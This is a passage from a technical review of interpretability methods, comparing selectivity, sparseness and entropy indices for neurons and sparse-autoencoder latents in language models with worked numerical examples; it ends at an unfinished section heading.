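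Ten latents had smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. Two of them were active at the end of one test sentence, one that responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and one that responded to counts of about 45 to 65. The ten covered the range up to 150, with about two active at most counts. Those that responded most to larger counts had wider curves.

A single curve of this kind can't identify the count. A latent with a symmetric peak at 45 has the same activation at 40 and at 50, and near 45 its activation barely changes from one count to the next. The neighbouring latent, which peaks at about 55, resolves both problems because it is more active at 50 than at 40 and its activation changes steeply near 45. Gurnee and colleagues could closely reconstruct the average activation vectors for all 150 counts using only the ten latents.

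Two curves can also separate the count from the overall strength of the signal, because the ratio of the two activations indicates the count and stays the same if both double. With only one latent, a higher activation could mean either that the count had moved towards the latent's peak or that the signal had grown stronger. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the vector's direction as the count and its length as the model's confidence.

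The ten curves are probably samples of a continuous representation. When the researchers plotted the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150, the points formed a smooth, twisting line, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The reconstruction from latents followed this line with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Ten peaks therefore don't show that the model sorts counts into ten bins.

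Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the counts lie on a curve in several dimensions. First, 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line would need vectors of very different lengths, which transformers handle badly, while a curve can keep the lengths similar and still separate neighbouring counts. Second, a matrix can rotate the curve. Certain attention heads use this to align the current count with the width of earlier lines, and so respond when the end of the line is near. These heads also have tuning curves, over the number of characters remaining. One head gives similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters remaining, but two others change most over different parts of the range, and the sum of all three outputs separates every value.

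Packing many values into few dimensions also affects the shape of the curves. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 linear classifiers, one for each count, and plotted each one's average response against the true count. Each curve peaked at the classifier's own count, fell on both sides and then rose slightly again farther out. The same rebound appears in a toy calculation that squeezes a circle of evenly spaced points into five dimensions. So a second, lower bump doesn't have to mean that a unit is periodic or responds to a second concept.

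T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar latents in open models. It ranked sparse-autoencoder latents by how much their mean activation varied across positions in the line, a measure that doesn't assume any particular curve shape. One of the top latents in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. The peaks of each model's top 20 covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. The curves in the much older GPT-2 were less clean and were concentrated towards the edges.

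However, T-Tech wrapped all its lines at 150 characters. A latent that responds to 88 characters remaining will therefore also peak near 62 characters used, and its curve can't show which count the latent follows. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two counts because they varied the line width.

### Maps over two operands

In a sum such as 36 + 59, a neuron may respond to the first number, the second or the result. To find out which, an experimenter can record its activation for every pair of numbers and draw a map with one number on each axis. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) for neurons in Llama-3-8B and three other models, measuring the activation at the equals sign.

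On such a map, a neuron that responds to a range of the first operand gives a band parallel to one axis, and one that responds to a range of the second gives a band parallel to the other. A neuron that responds to a range of results gives a diagonal band, because operand pairs with the same sum lie along a diagonal. Regular stripes indicate a response to a remainder, such as whether an operand is even. One neuron in Llama-3-8B was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68.

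A one-dimensional curve can misrepresent such neurons. Suppose a neuron fires only when the sum is between 50 and 59. Its curve over the first operand is high from 30 to 39 when the second operand is 20, and from 10 to 19 when the second operand is 40. Averaging over all second operands from 0 to 99 is more misleading, because the curve is then flat up to 50 and falls to zero at 60. A neuron narrowly tuned to the sum therefore looks like one that detects small first operands. If the curve over one operand moves when the other changes, the experimenter needs the full map over both operands.

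Unlike Wu and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues first found the neurons with the largest effect on the answer, 200 in each of 16 layers for each operation, and only then examined what activated them. For each neuron, they compared the pairs that activated it most with the pairs that a simple rule would predict, and accepted the rule if the overlap was above 0.6. They could assign at least one rule to 91% of the neurons. The rules came from patterns they noticed by eye, and they concede that such categories may reflect what people find recognizable. A rule that barely passes the 0.6 threshold can also leave much of the neuron's activity unexplained.

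Latents can have even more specific maps. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a latent that activates when the two operands end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. On a map of operands from 0 to 99, its activations would form a grid of isolated points ten apart in each direction. A curve over the first operand would show spikes at 6, 16, 26 and so on, but it wouldn't show that the second operand has to end in 9.

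No single neuron or latent of this kind determines the answer. For 36 + 59, a neuron for sums in the nineties leaves ten candidates and a latent for answers ending in 5 leaves every tenth number, but only 95 fits both. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models do arithmetic by adding up many such hints.

### The evidence for logarithmic coding

Several researchers have proposed that language models represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, with 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. Wu and colleagues derive this from an argument about efficiency. Suppose a model represents n by a single coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1, which the rest of the network can read only with a fixed amount of noise. Neighbouring numbers are easy to tell apart where φ is steep, but φ has only a total rise of 1 to spend. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency p(n), the best choice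 maximizes

∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

and the solution is φ′(n) ∝ p(n). The coordinate should be steepest at the most common numbers. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, then φ(n) is proportional to log n.

Real text comes fairly close to this. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that their frequency was proportional to about 1/n^0.77. By the argument above, the coordinate should then grow roughly as n^0.23. The distance from 100 to 200 would be about 1.7 times the distance from 10 to 20. This ratio is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear scale.

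The argument concerns one coordinate, not the tuning of individual neurons. It also predicts a monotonic code, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a description of the ideal, which the models only partly follow.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested the spacing directly. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, projected the models' activation vectors onto the direction of greatest variance, and measured how the gap between neighbouring groups changed. Their measure, β, is the ratio of each gap to the one before, which would be 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. Across six models, β was between 0.54 and 1.33.

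Each power of ten also adds a digit, so a model that registered only the number's length would give a similar result. AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for this with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings gave almost the same β as the numbers (0.53 against 0.54) and were nearly as well ordered. In Llama-2-7B they were poorly ordered, so length is a better explanation for the Pythia result than for the Llama one.

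The result also depends on the projection. When AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the direction that best matched the numerical values, β rose to between 1.15 and 14.9. These higher values don't refute a logarithmic scale, because fitting a linear direction can succeed even when the representation is curved. For example, a linear probe predicted character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985, although the average vectors for those counts lie along a twisting curve.

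Cacioli avoided having to choose a direction by comparing distances between whole activation vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the Llama-3-8B layers with the clearest pattern, differences in log n explained 83–88% of the variance in these distances, while differences in n explained 14–32%. The logarithmic account also fit better in all the later layers tested in Llama and Mistral. Number length had a smaller effect, accounting for 8–15% of the variance, compared with 55–63% for log magnitude.

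This is the strongest evidence for logarithmic spacing, but it comes from a few models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its link to behaviour is weak. Llama could tell two quantities apart when they differed by about 20%, which is within the human range, but Mistral showed no such pattern despite its similar geometry. Changing the activations along the magnitude direction affected comparisons mainly in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest. Cacioli also describes competing findings, including evidence that models represent each digit separately as a point on a circle.

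Logarithmic distances between number representations don't imply Weber-like tuning in single units. If every unit responded in proportion to log n, each with a different slope, the distance between the vectors for two numbers would depend only on the difference between their logarithms, yet no unit would have a peak or a tuning width. Units with bell-shaped tuning curves and Weber-like widths would also make distance depend on this difference, but the distance would stop growing once the numbers were too far apart to activate the same units.

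The widths have received less attention. In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) study a vision network that counts objects and report number codes that are bell-shaped on a logarithmic axis, similar to those in macaque parietal cortex. In language models, the clearest case of widening is the character-count latents. Gurnee and colleagues compare this widening with the way animals perceive number, but widening alone doesn't show that width is proportional to the count. For instance, if a model's estimate of the count accumulated independent errors from each token, the spread would grow with the square root of the count, so k in the width formula would be 0.5 instead of 1. The two approximate ranges above, 35–55 and 45–65, are equally wide and too close together to distinguish these possibilities.

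Wu and colleagues' parabolas don't give widths for number neurons, because a parabola has no baseline from which to measure half-height. An experimenter could fit each peaked neuron with one bell curve over n and another over log n, then compare the fits on held-out numbers. The range would have to extend well beyond 40, because a neuron that prefers 32 and has a ratio of 1.25 reaches half-height only at 40, the last number tested, and most of the right side of its curve would be missing.

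## Indices built on differences between category means

For unordered categories such as languages, the simplest selectivity indices take the difference between two category means and divide it by their sum.

### The range index and the contrast index

These indices come from research on vision. Neuroscientists compare a cell's response to a line at its preferred angle, R_pref, with its response to a line at right angles to that, R_orth. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, distinguish two versions:

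OI = (R_pref − R_orth) / R_pref

OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

A cell that responds half as strongly to the line at right angles as to its preferred line scores 0.5 on the first version and 0.33 on the second. Both versions are in use, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which formula each paper uses. Direction selectivity indices have the same form but replace R_orth with the response to movement in the opposite direction.

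Languages have no right angles or opposites, so the preferred category has to be compared with something else. The range index uses the category with the lowest mean:

range index = (m_max − m_min) / (m_max + m_min)

The contrast index uses the average of all the other categories, m_rest:

contrast index = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

Morcos and colleagues modelled the contrast index on three neuroscience studies published between 1982 and 2006, but found that it poorly predicted a unit's importance to the network. The hidden layers of their image classifiers used ReLU, so no mean could be negative, and both indices therefore run from 0, for a unit with the same mean in every category, to 1. A unit has a range index of 1 if it outputs zero for every input in at least one category, and a contrast index of 1 if it does so in all categories but one.

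| Unit | Means | Range index | Contrast index |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| U2 | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| U3 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| U4 | 18, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The indices agree on U1 and U4 because the four other categories have equal means, so the lowest of these means is also their average. For U2 and U3, the range index uses only the highest and lowest means, 8 and 0, and gives both units the maximum score. The contrast index gives them lower scores because it also includes the categories in between, which raise m_rest to 2 for U2 and 3 for U3.

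U4 scores far below U1 although the gap between its means is the same. Adding a constant b to all of U1's means leaves the numerator at 7 but raises the denominator from 9 to 9 + 2b, so any constant baseline lowers both indices. Multiplying every mean by the same number has no effect. A unit with means of 0.08, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 therefore scores 0.78, like U1, although it is almost inactive. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator so that a completely silent unit scores 0 instead of causing a division by zero. This is too small to noticeably change the scores of weak units, so an experimenter who wants to exclude them has to set a separate minimum activation.

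Both indices are easier to interpret as ratios. A score of c means that the higher response is (1 + c) / (1 − c) times the lower one, so 0.33 is a factor of 2, U1's 0.78 is a factor of 8, and 0.9 is a factor of 19. The threshold for calling a cell "selective" can be much lower than these scores. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* required face-selective cells to respond at least 1.3 times as strongly to faces as to houses, which is a score of 0.13, low enough that even U4 would qualify.

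Studies also differ in how they compute m_rest. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) averages the means of the other categories, so each category counts equally. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) averages over all the other images, so larger categories count for more. The two methods agree when the categories are equal in size. But suppose U2 is tested on 100 texts from every category except B. With 600 texts in B, the second method gives a contrast index of 0.20, and with 10 texts in B it gives 0.94. The first method gives 0.60 in both cases.

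### Negative means

The contrast index fails when activations can be negative, as they can in most current language models. Take a unit with means of 4, −2, −2, −2 and −2. Its index is (4 + 2) / (4 − 2) = 3, which is outside the scale. If the first mean is 2, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. If the first mean is 1, the index is −3.

The score also depends on the sign of a gated neuron, which is arbitrary. If U1's sign is reversed, its highest category mean is −1 and the other four average −2.75, so its contrast index changes from 0.78 to −0.47.

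Neuroscientists have the same problem when subtracting a cell's background activity leaves some negative values. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* excluded orientation scores below 0 or above 2, which removed 2,534 of 26,186 values, or nearly 10%. Excluding scores isn't a good option for gated neurons, because their negative activations are as much a part of the computation as their positive ones.

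Other studies change the formula or the data. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* uses absolute values in the denominator. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* assigns a score of 1 when the response to faces is positive and the response to other objects is negative. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* replaces negative means with zero. One can also subtract the lowest mean from all the others, or use the frequency of activation instead of the mean activation.

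The table compares four of these repairs for the contrast index. The entries in the last column hold if every response is close to its category mean and a unit counts as active when its activation is above zero.

| Means | No repair | Absolute values | Rectified means | Minimum subtracted | Frequency above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
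| −1, −3, −3, −3, −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | 1 | undefined |
| 18, 11, 11, 11, 11 (U4) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |

With either absolute values or rectification, the index is exactly 1 when the preferred mean is positive and the others are all negative. Means of 0.1 and −0.1 get the same score as 4 and −2, so in these cases the index doesn't measure the size of the difference.

With rectification, the index also depends on whether responses are averaged before or after they are rectified. Suppose a unit responds with 4 to every text in A, while in each other category half the responses are 6 and half are −10. The other categories' means are −2, so rectifying the means gives a contrast index of 1. Rectifying each response first raises those means to 3 and gives an index of 0.14. The second result is more informative, because the unit responds more strongly to half the texts outside A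 than to those in it. Treating the positive and negative halves of a gated neuron as two units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, has the same effect and also keeps the negative responses.

Subtracting the minimum removes any constant baseline, so U1 and U4 both score 1. However, the range index then equals 1 for every unit whose means are not all identical, even a nearly flat unit with means of 5.1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, so it can't show how selective a unit is.

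Mazurek and colleagues describe subtracting the response to a blank screen, a baseline that doesn't depend on the other stimuli. Language models have no obvious equivalent. One could subtract the unit's mean over a large sample of web text, but any category with a below-average response would have a negative mean, and the original problem would return.

Frequencies can't be negative, so the index stays between 0 and 1, but it now depends on the threshold for counting a unit as active. If U1's responses stay close to their means, U1 counts as active on every text at a threshold of 0, which gives an index of 0, but only on A at a threshold of 4, which gives an index of 1. Frequencies also don't measure how far a response exceeds the threshold.

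### Measures that include the spread

Dividing by the spread of the responses instead of the sum of the means avoids these problems, because a standard deviation is never negative. The simplest such measure is d-prime. For two groups of texts with means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀,

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Suppose two units both have U1's means, but the standard deviation within every category is 1 for the first unit and 7 for the second. Both have a contrast index of 0.78, but d-prime between A and the other categories is 7 for the first unit and 1 for the second. If the responses are roughly bell-shaped, guessing "A" whenever the activation is above 4.5 will classify over 99.9% of texts correctly with the first unit, but only 69% with the second.

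Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet, an image classifier, that had a contrast index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies even though its responses to them varied widely. Its activations on 1,241 photographs of monarchs ranged from 0 to 95 and were exactly 0 for 72 of the photographs.

These indices can also compare groups other than one category and the rest. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compares responses to faces and to objects, and selects cells with a peak d-prime of at least 0.2. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* compares responses to the most and least preferred face images, so its index is like a range index with the spread in the denominator.

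A difference in means summarizes lopsided responses poorly, so a unit with a low d-prime can still be informative. The earlier unit that gave 80 to a tenth of English sentences and 0 to the rest has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 24 on English. If it also gives 0 to every other language, its d-prime is only 0.47, but any activation of 80 identifies the text as English with certainty.

The t statistic also takes the number of texts into account. AlKhamissi and colleagues used Welch's version, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

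t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts. They compared sentences with strings of non-words and selected the units with the highest positive t, whose ablation severely disrupted the models' language. They recorded residual-stream coordinates, which are often negative, so the contrast index wouldn't have worked.

When both groups contain n texts, t equals d-prime × √(n/2), so ranking units by t gives the same order as ranking them by d-prime. The size of t is harder to interpret because it also depends on the number of texts. With AlKhamissi and colleagues' 240 texts per group, a d-prime of 0.2 gives a t of 2.2, which would pass the usual 5% significance test for a single unit. With 2,400 texts per group, the same d-prime gives a t of 6.9. The larger t is stronger evidence that the two means differ, but the unit is no more selective.

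To compare layers, AlKhamissi and colleagues add up 1 − p over each layer's units that have p below 0.05 after correcting for the number of tests, then divide by the total number of units in the layer. Each significant unit contributes between 0.95 and 1, so the resulting index is close to the share of units that are significant. Using more texts would raise the index, because weaker differences would then become significant.

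Another approach is to measure how much of a unit's variance a label explains. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) does this for labels that either apply to a token or don't, such as "contains a digit". If v is the activation, y is 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere, and β is the share of tokens with the label, the score is

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

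The expression in square brackets is the average variance within the two groups. The score is 0 if knowing the label leaves the variance unchanged and 1 if it removes all the variance.

The researchers ran several hundred such tests on neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained models. The most common type of neuron responded to a particular word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 English letters, they found neurons that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. When they shifted the labels by one token, they also found many neurons that responded to the previous token, which they had mostly missed using labels for the current token. Neurons with counterparts are fairly stable during training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models and found that over 80% of these neurons still had counterparts at later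 checkpoints.

A label's frequency strongly affects how much variance it can explain. If a unit has the same standard deviation with and without the label, the score is

β(1 − β)d′² / (1 + β(1 − β)d′²)

For a d-prime of 7, the fraction of a neuron's activation variance that the label explains is 0.89 if the label applies to 20% of tokens, 0.33 if it applies to 1%, and 0.005 if it applies to one token in 10,000. A neuron for a rare word has to be almost silent on other tokens to get a high score, so comparing scores for rare and common labels can be misleading.

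With more than two categories of equal size, the variance explained is the variance of the category means divided by the total variance. The next table gives the scores of the four invented units, assuming their responses have a standard deviation of 1 within each category.

| Unit | Contrast index | d-prime, A against the rest | Variance explained by "A or not" | Variance explained by all five categories |
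|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.78 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| U2 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| U3 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| U4 | 0.24 | 7.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

U1 and U4 now have identical scores, because adding a constant to every response changes neither the differences nor the spread. U2 has the lowest d-prime because its high responses to B count as part of "the rest," which brings the two means closer together and widens the spread. For the same reason, "A or not" explains only 35% of U2's variance, while all five categories explain 94%. U3 has a different mean for every category and U1 has a different mean for only one, yet the five categories explain 89% of the variance in both. Variance explained measures how strongly the response depends on the category, but doesn't identify which categories are responsible.

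### The number and grain of the categories

Changing the categories can change a unit's score even if its responses stay the same. Suppose a unit has a mean of 8 on Romance languages and 1 on each of four other language families, which gives a contrast index of 0.78. Splitting the Romance category into French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Romanian, each with a mean of 8, lowers the contrast index to 0.28, because the other eight categories average 4.5 whichever of the five counts as preferred. The range index is still 0.78, because the highest and lowest means are the same. If each category has a standard deviation of 1 and the same number of texts, d-prime for the preferred category against the rest falls from 7 to 1.3.

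Splitting the same texts into finer subcategories increases the variance explained by the full set of categories if subcategories within any original category have different means, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Adding categories that the unit ignores raises the contrast index. If a unit responds equally to k of K categories and is silent on the rest, the index is

(K − k) / (K + k − 2)

A unit that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese, and to no other language, has a contrast index of 0.60 in a test of five languages and 0.90 in a test of twenty. With 1,000 categories, a unit that responds equally to 50 of them and to no others still scores 0.91. The large number of categories may partly explain why Gale and colleagues, who tested AlexNet on 1,000 image categories, found a contrast index above 0.9 in 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined in one layer.

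Categories that are too fine can hide what a unit responds to. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes many neurons that are active on all non-English text. If such a neuron has a mean activation of 0 on English and 8 on each of four other languages, its contrast index is 0.14 when each language is its own category, but 1 when the categories are "English" and "not English".

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) report the categories along with the score. They take the N images that activate a neuron most and find M, the smallest number of categories that account for a chosen share of the activation. The score is (N − M) / (N − 1). If a neuron's top 100 images come from 20 breeds of dog and all 20 are needed to reach the chosen share, the neuron scores 0.81, but the list of categories shows that all the images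 are of dogs.

For languages, it helps to compute the index both across families and within the preferred family. The Romance unit scores 0.78 across families and 0 within Romance, which describes it better than a single score of 0.28 across nine mixed categories. Even an untuned unit will usually score slightly above 0, because chance differences leave one category with a higher mean than the others.

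### What each index measures and requires

| Index | Responds to | Ignores | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range index | Ratio of the highest mean to the lowest; constant baseline | Categories in between; spread | Non-negative means |
| Contrast index | Ratio of the highest mean to the average of the rest; constant baseline; number and grain of categories | How responses are divided among the other categories; spread | Non-negative means; the same categories for every unit compared |
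| d-prime | Difference between two means relative to their spread | Constant baseline; number of texts | Individual responses; two stated groups |
| t statistic | Difference between two means relative to their spread; number of texts | Constant baseline | Individual responses; the same numbers of texts for every unit compared |
| Variance explained | Differences between means relative to the total spread; frequency of each label | Constant baseline; which category has the highest mean | Individual responses; similar label frequencies in any comparison |

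## Measures of sparsity and entropy across categories

The contrast index ranks U1 above U2, although U2 responds to only two of the five categories and U1 responds at least a little to all five. Measures of sparsity capture this difference because they do not single out a preferred category and depend on how unevenly the responses are distributed across all categories.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

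Neuroscientists use "sparse" in two senses. Lifetime sparseness describes how one unit's responses are distributed across stimuli, and population sparseness describes how the responses to one stimulus are distributed across units. In a table with a row for each unit and a column for each stimulus, lifetime sparseness summarizes a row and population sparseness summarizes a column.

High lifetime sparseness doesn't imply high population sparseness, or vice versa. Suppose an experimenter presents 100 stimuli to 100 units, and every unit responds only to stimulus 1. Each unit has the highest possible lifetime sparseness, but the population response to stimulus 1 isn't sparse, because every unit is active. If each unit responded to a different stimulus instead, both kinds of sparseness would be at their maximum.

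Selectivity is a property of single units, so lifetime sparseness is the relevant kind here. Training a sparse autoencoder rewards population sparseness, which makes the average latent inactive on most tokens, but a few latents could still be active on nearly all of them.

### The Treves-Rolls measure

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, define sparseness as

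a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

and credit the measure to earlier work by Treves and Rolls. If a unit gives the same response to a fifth of the stimuli and no response to the rest, a is 0.2. Over C categories, a runs from 1/C for a unit that responds to one category to 1 for a unit that responds equally to all of them, so a low a means a sparse response. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a version by Vinje and Gallant that reverses the scale and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

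S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/C)

For U1, the average of the five category means is 2.4 and the average of their squares is 13.6, so a = 5.76/13.6 = 0.424 and S = (1 − 0.424)/0.8 = 0.72. The same calculation gives an S of 0.75 for U2, 0.42 for U3 and 0.06 for U4, so U2 now ranks first.

The division by 1 − 1/C matters when there are few categories. Without it, U1 would score 0.58. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* omits it when measuring units of an image network over 2,000 images, where the division would change almost nothing.

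Because the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, one can also write

a = 1 / (1 + (σ/m)²)

where m is the average of the category means and σ is their standard deviation. S therefore depends only on the ratio of the spread to the average. Doubling every response leaves it unchanged, but a constant baseline raises m without changing σ, which is why U4 scores so much lower than U1.

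Rolls and Tovee also had to decide how to treat the baseline. They recorded cells in the temporal cortex of two macaques, using 23 pictures of faces and 45 of natural scenes, and included only cells that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face. Even among these selective cells, a averaged 0.65, equivalent to an S of 0.36. When they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate and set negative results to zero, a fell to 0.33, equivalent to an S of 0.68. They put more weight on the first figure, partly because the next cell receives the total firing rate. Over the faces alone, a was 0.60 even after the subtraction, so cells that strongly preferred faces to scenes were still broadly tuned among faces.

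For a unit that responds equally to k of C categories and not at all to the others, S is (C − k)/(C − 1). With five categories, S falls in equal steps from 1 when the unit responds to one category to 0 when it responds to all five.

Negative activations cause fewer problems for S than for the contrast index. Reversing the sign of every response leaves S unchanged, and S is undefined only if all the means are zero. However, S can exceed 1 when positive and negative means cancel. For example, means of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 average zero, so a is 0 and S is 1.25.

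The formula also gives population sparseness if r runs over units instead of categories. The four invented units respond to category E with 1, 0, 0 and 11, which gives an S of 0.94, but much of this comes from U4's high baseline. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* avoids this problem by dividing each unit's responses by its mean. Doing the same here lowers S to 0.74. A simpler population measure is activity sparseness, which *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* defines as the fraction of units that a stimulus leaves inactive.

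An experimenter also has to decide whether to compute S from category means or from individual texts. Suppose a unit's activation is 80 on a random 2% of texts, whatever their language, and 0 on the rest. Over individual texts, a is 0.02 and S is close to 1. Over languages, S is 0 because every language has a mean of 1.6. The first result shows only that the unit is rarely active, so measuring selectivity among stated categories requires the category means.

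### The Gini coefficient and kurtosis

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is another measure of uneven responses. It averages the difference between every pair of category means and divides by twice the overall mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2C²m)

It runs from 0 for equal means to 1 − 1/C, or 0.8 with five categories. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* reports it alongside excess kurtosis, which is

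K = mean of (r − m)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 makes K zero for a normal distribution. K is high when a few responses lie very far from the mean. The table gives all three measures, computed from the category means.

| Unit | Means | S | Gini | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| U2 | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −1.83 |
| U3 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −1.30 |
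| U4 | 18, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

S squares the responses, so the largest ones dominate it. The Gini coefficient uses unsquared differences between responses and gives more weight to how many categories are near zero. The two measures can therefore rank units differently. A unit with means of 8, 7, 2, 0 and 0 has an S of 0.63, which is lower than U1's, but a Gini coefficient of 0.54, which is higher than U1's.

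Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so it is more sensitive to infrequent events than to frequent ones, as *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* notes. It ranks U2 last because two high values out of five are not rare enough to count as extremes. U1 and U4 tie because a constant baseline changes neither the deviations nor σ. Kurtosis also works with negative activations.

Kurtosis is a poor measure for five category means because it cannot exceed 0.25. Any unit with four equal means and one different mean reaches that value. With 100 categories, a unit with 99 equal means and one different mean scores 95. Kurtosis therefore suits large sets of individual responses, and its values are comparable only between sets of the same size.

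### Entropy of activation rates

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. Rolls and Tovee describe an index of "breadth of tuning" that Smith and Travers introduced in 1979. One divides a cell's response to each stimulus by its total response to get shares qᵢ, then computes

H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

and scales the result so that equal responses score 1. Most of the face cells in an earlier study scored between 0.8 and 1.0 on a set of five faces.

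With base-2 logarithms, H is in bits, and 2^H can be read as an effective number of categories. This number is 2 for U2, 3 for U1, 3.6 for U3 and 4.9 for U4. Entropy therefore ranks U2 first, as S does.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, applied the same formula to how often a neuron is active in each language. They call the result language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Their main tests covered seven languages, with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each. For every MLP neuron and every language k, they computed

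pₖ = share of the tokens in language k on which the neuron is active

In gated models, a neuron counts as active when the gate's output, SiLU(g), is above zero, whatever the value of u. The neuron's activation rates in each language are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1, and the entropy of the resulting distribution is the neuron's score. A low score means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. The 1% of neurons with the lowest scores are kept.

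Dividing by the sum removes all information about how active the neuron is overall. Take a neuron with activation rates of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in five languages. The rates add up to 1.2, so the shares are 0.667 for the first language and 0.083 for each of the others, and the entropy is 1.585 bits. A neuron with rates of 0.008, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 has the same shares and the same entropy, although it is active on fewer than one token in a hundred in every language.

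LAPE therefore needs an activity threshold. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. They select a neuron only if its rate exceeds this threshold in at least one language, and assign it to every language where it does. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that the results depend heavily on the thresholds, and gives an activity threshold of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B.

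These values are strict because a neuron has to be active on more than half the tokens of a language. A neuron that responded only to a common French word would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but the threshold would exclude it. LAPE therefore selects neurons that are active throughout text in a language and misses those that detect particular words.

Low entropy also doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to one language. A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 60% of Japanese tokens and no tokens in five other languages has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is active on 80% of Chinese tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 2.09 bits. LAPE therefore ranks the shared neuron as more selective, just as S ranks U2 above U1. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which extended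 LAPE to sparse-autoencoder latents, notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low.

Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. The counts for the individual languages add up to about 34,500, so each neuron was assigned to 1.5 languages on average. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were shared between the two. Most languages had between 5,000 and 6,200 neurons, while English had only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer neurons specific to English because English is its dominant language.

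Later studies have mostly kept the formula and changed the criteria for selecting neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first discards neurons with no activation rate above the 95th percentile, then selects between 1% and 5% of the rest. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to neurons and latents and uses the more cautious term "language-associated".

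Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead included the activity level in the score, which became

score = H − λ × (highest pₖ)

For Llama-3.1-8B, their procedure gives a λ of 0.341. With this value and natural logarithms, the two equal-entropy neurons above would score 0.83 and 1.10, so the more active neuron ranks ahead.

### Comparing whole distributions

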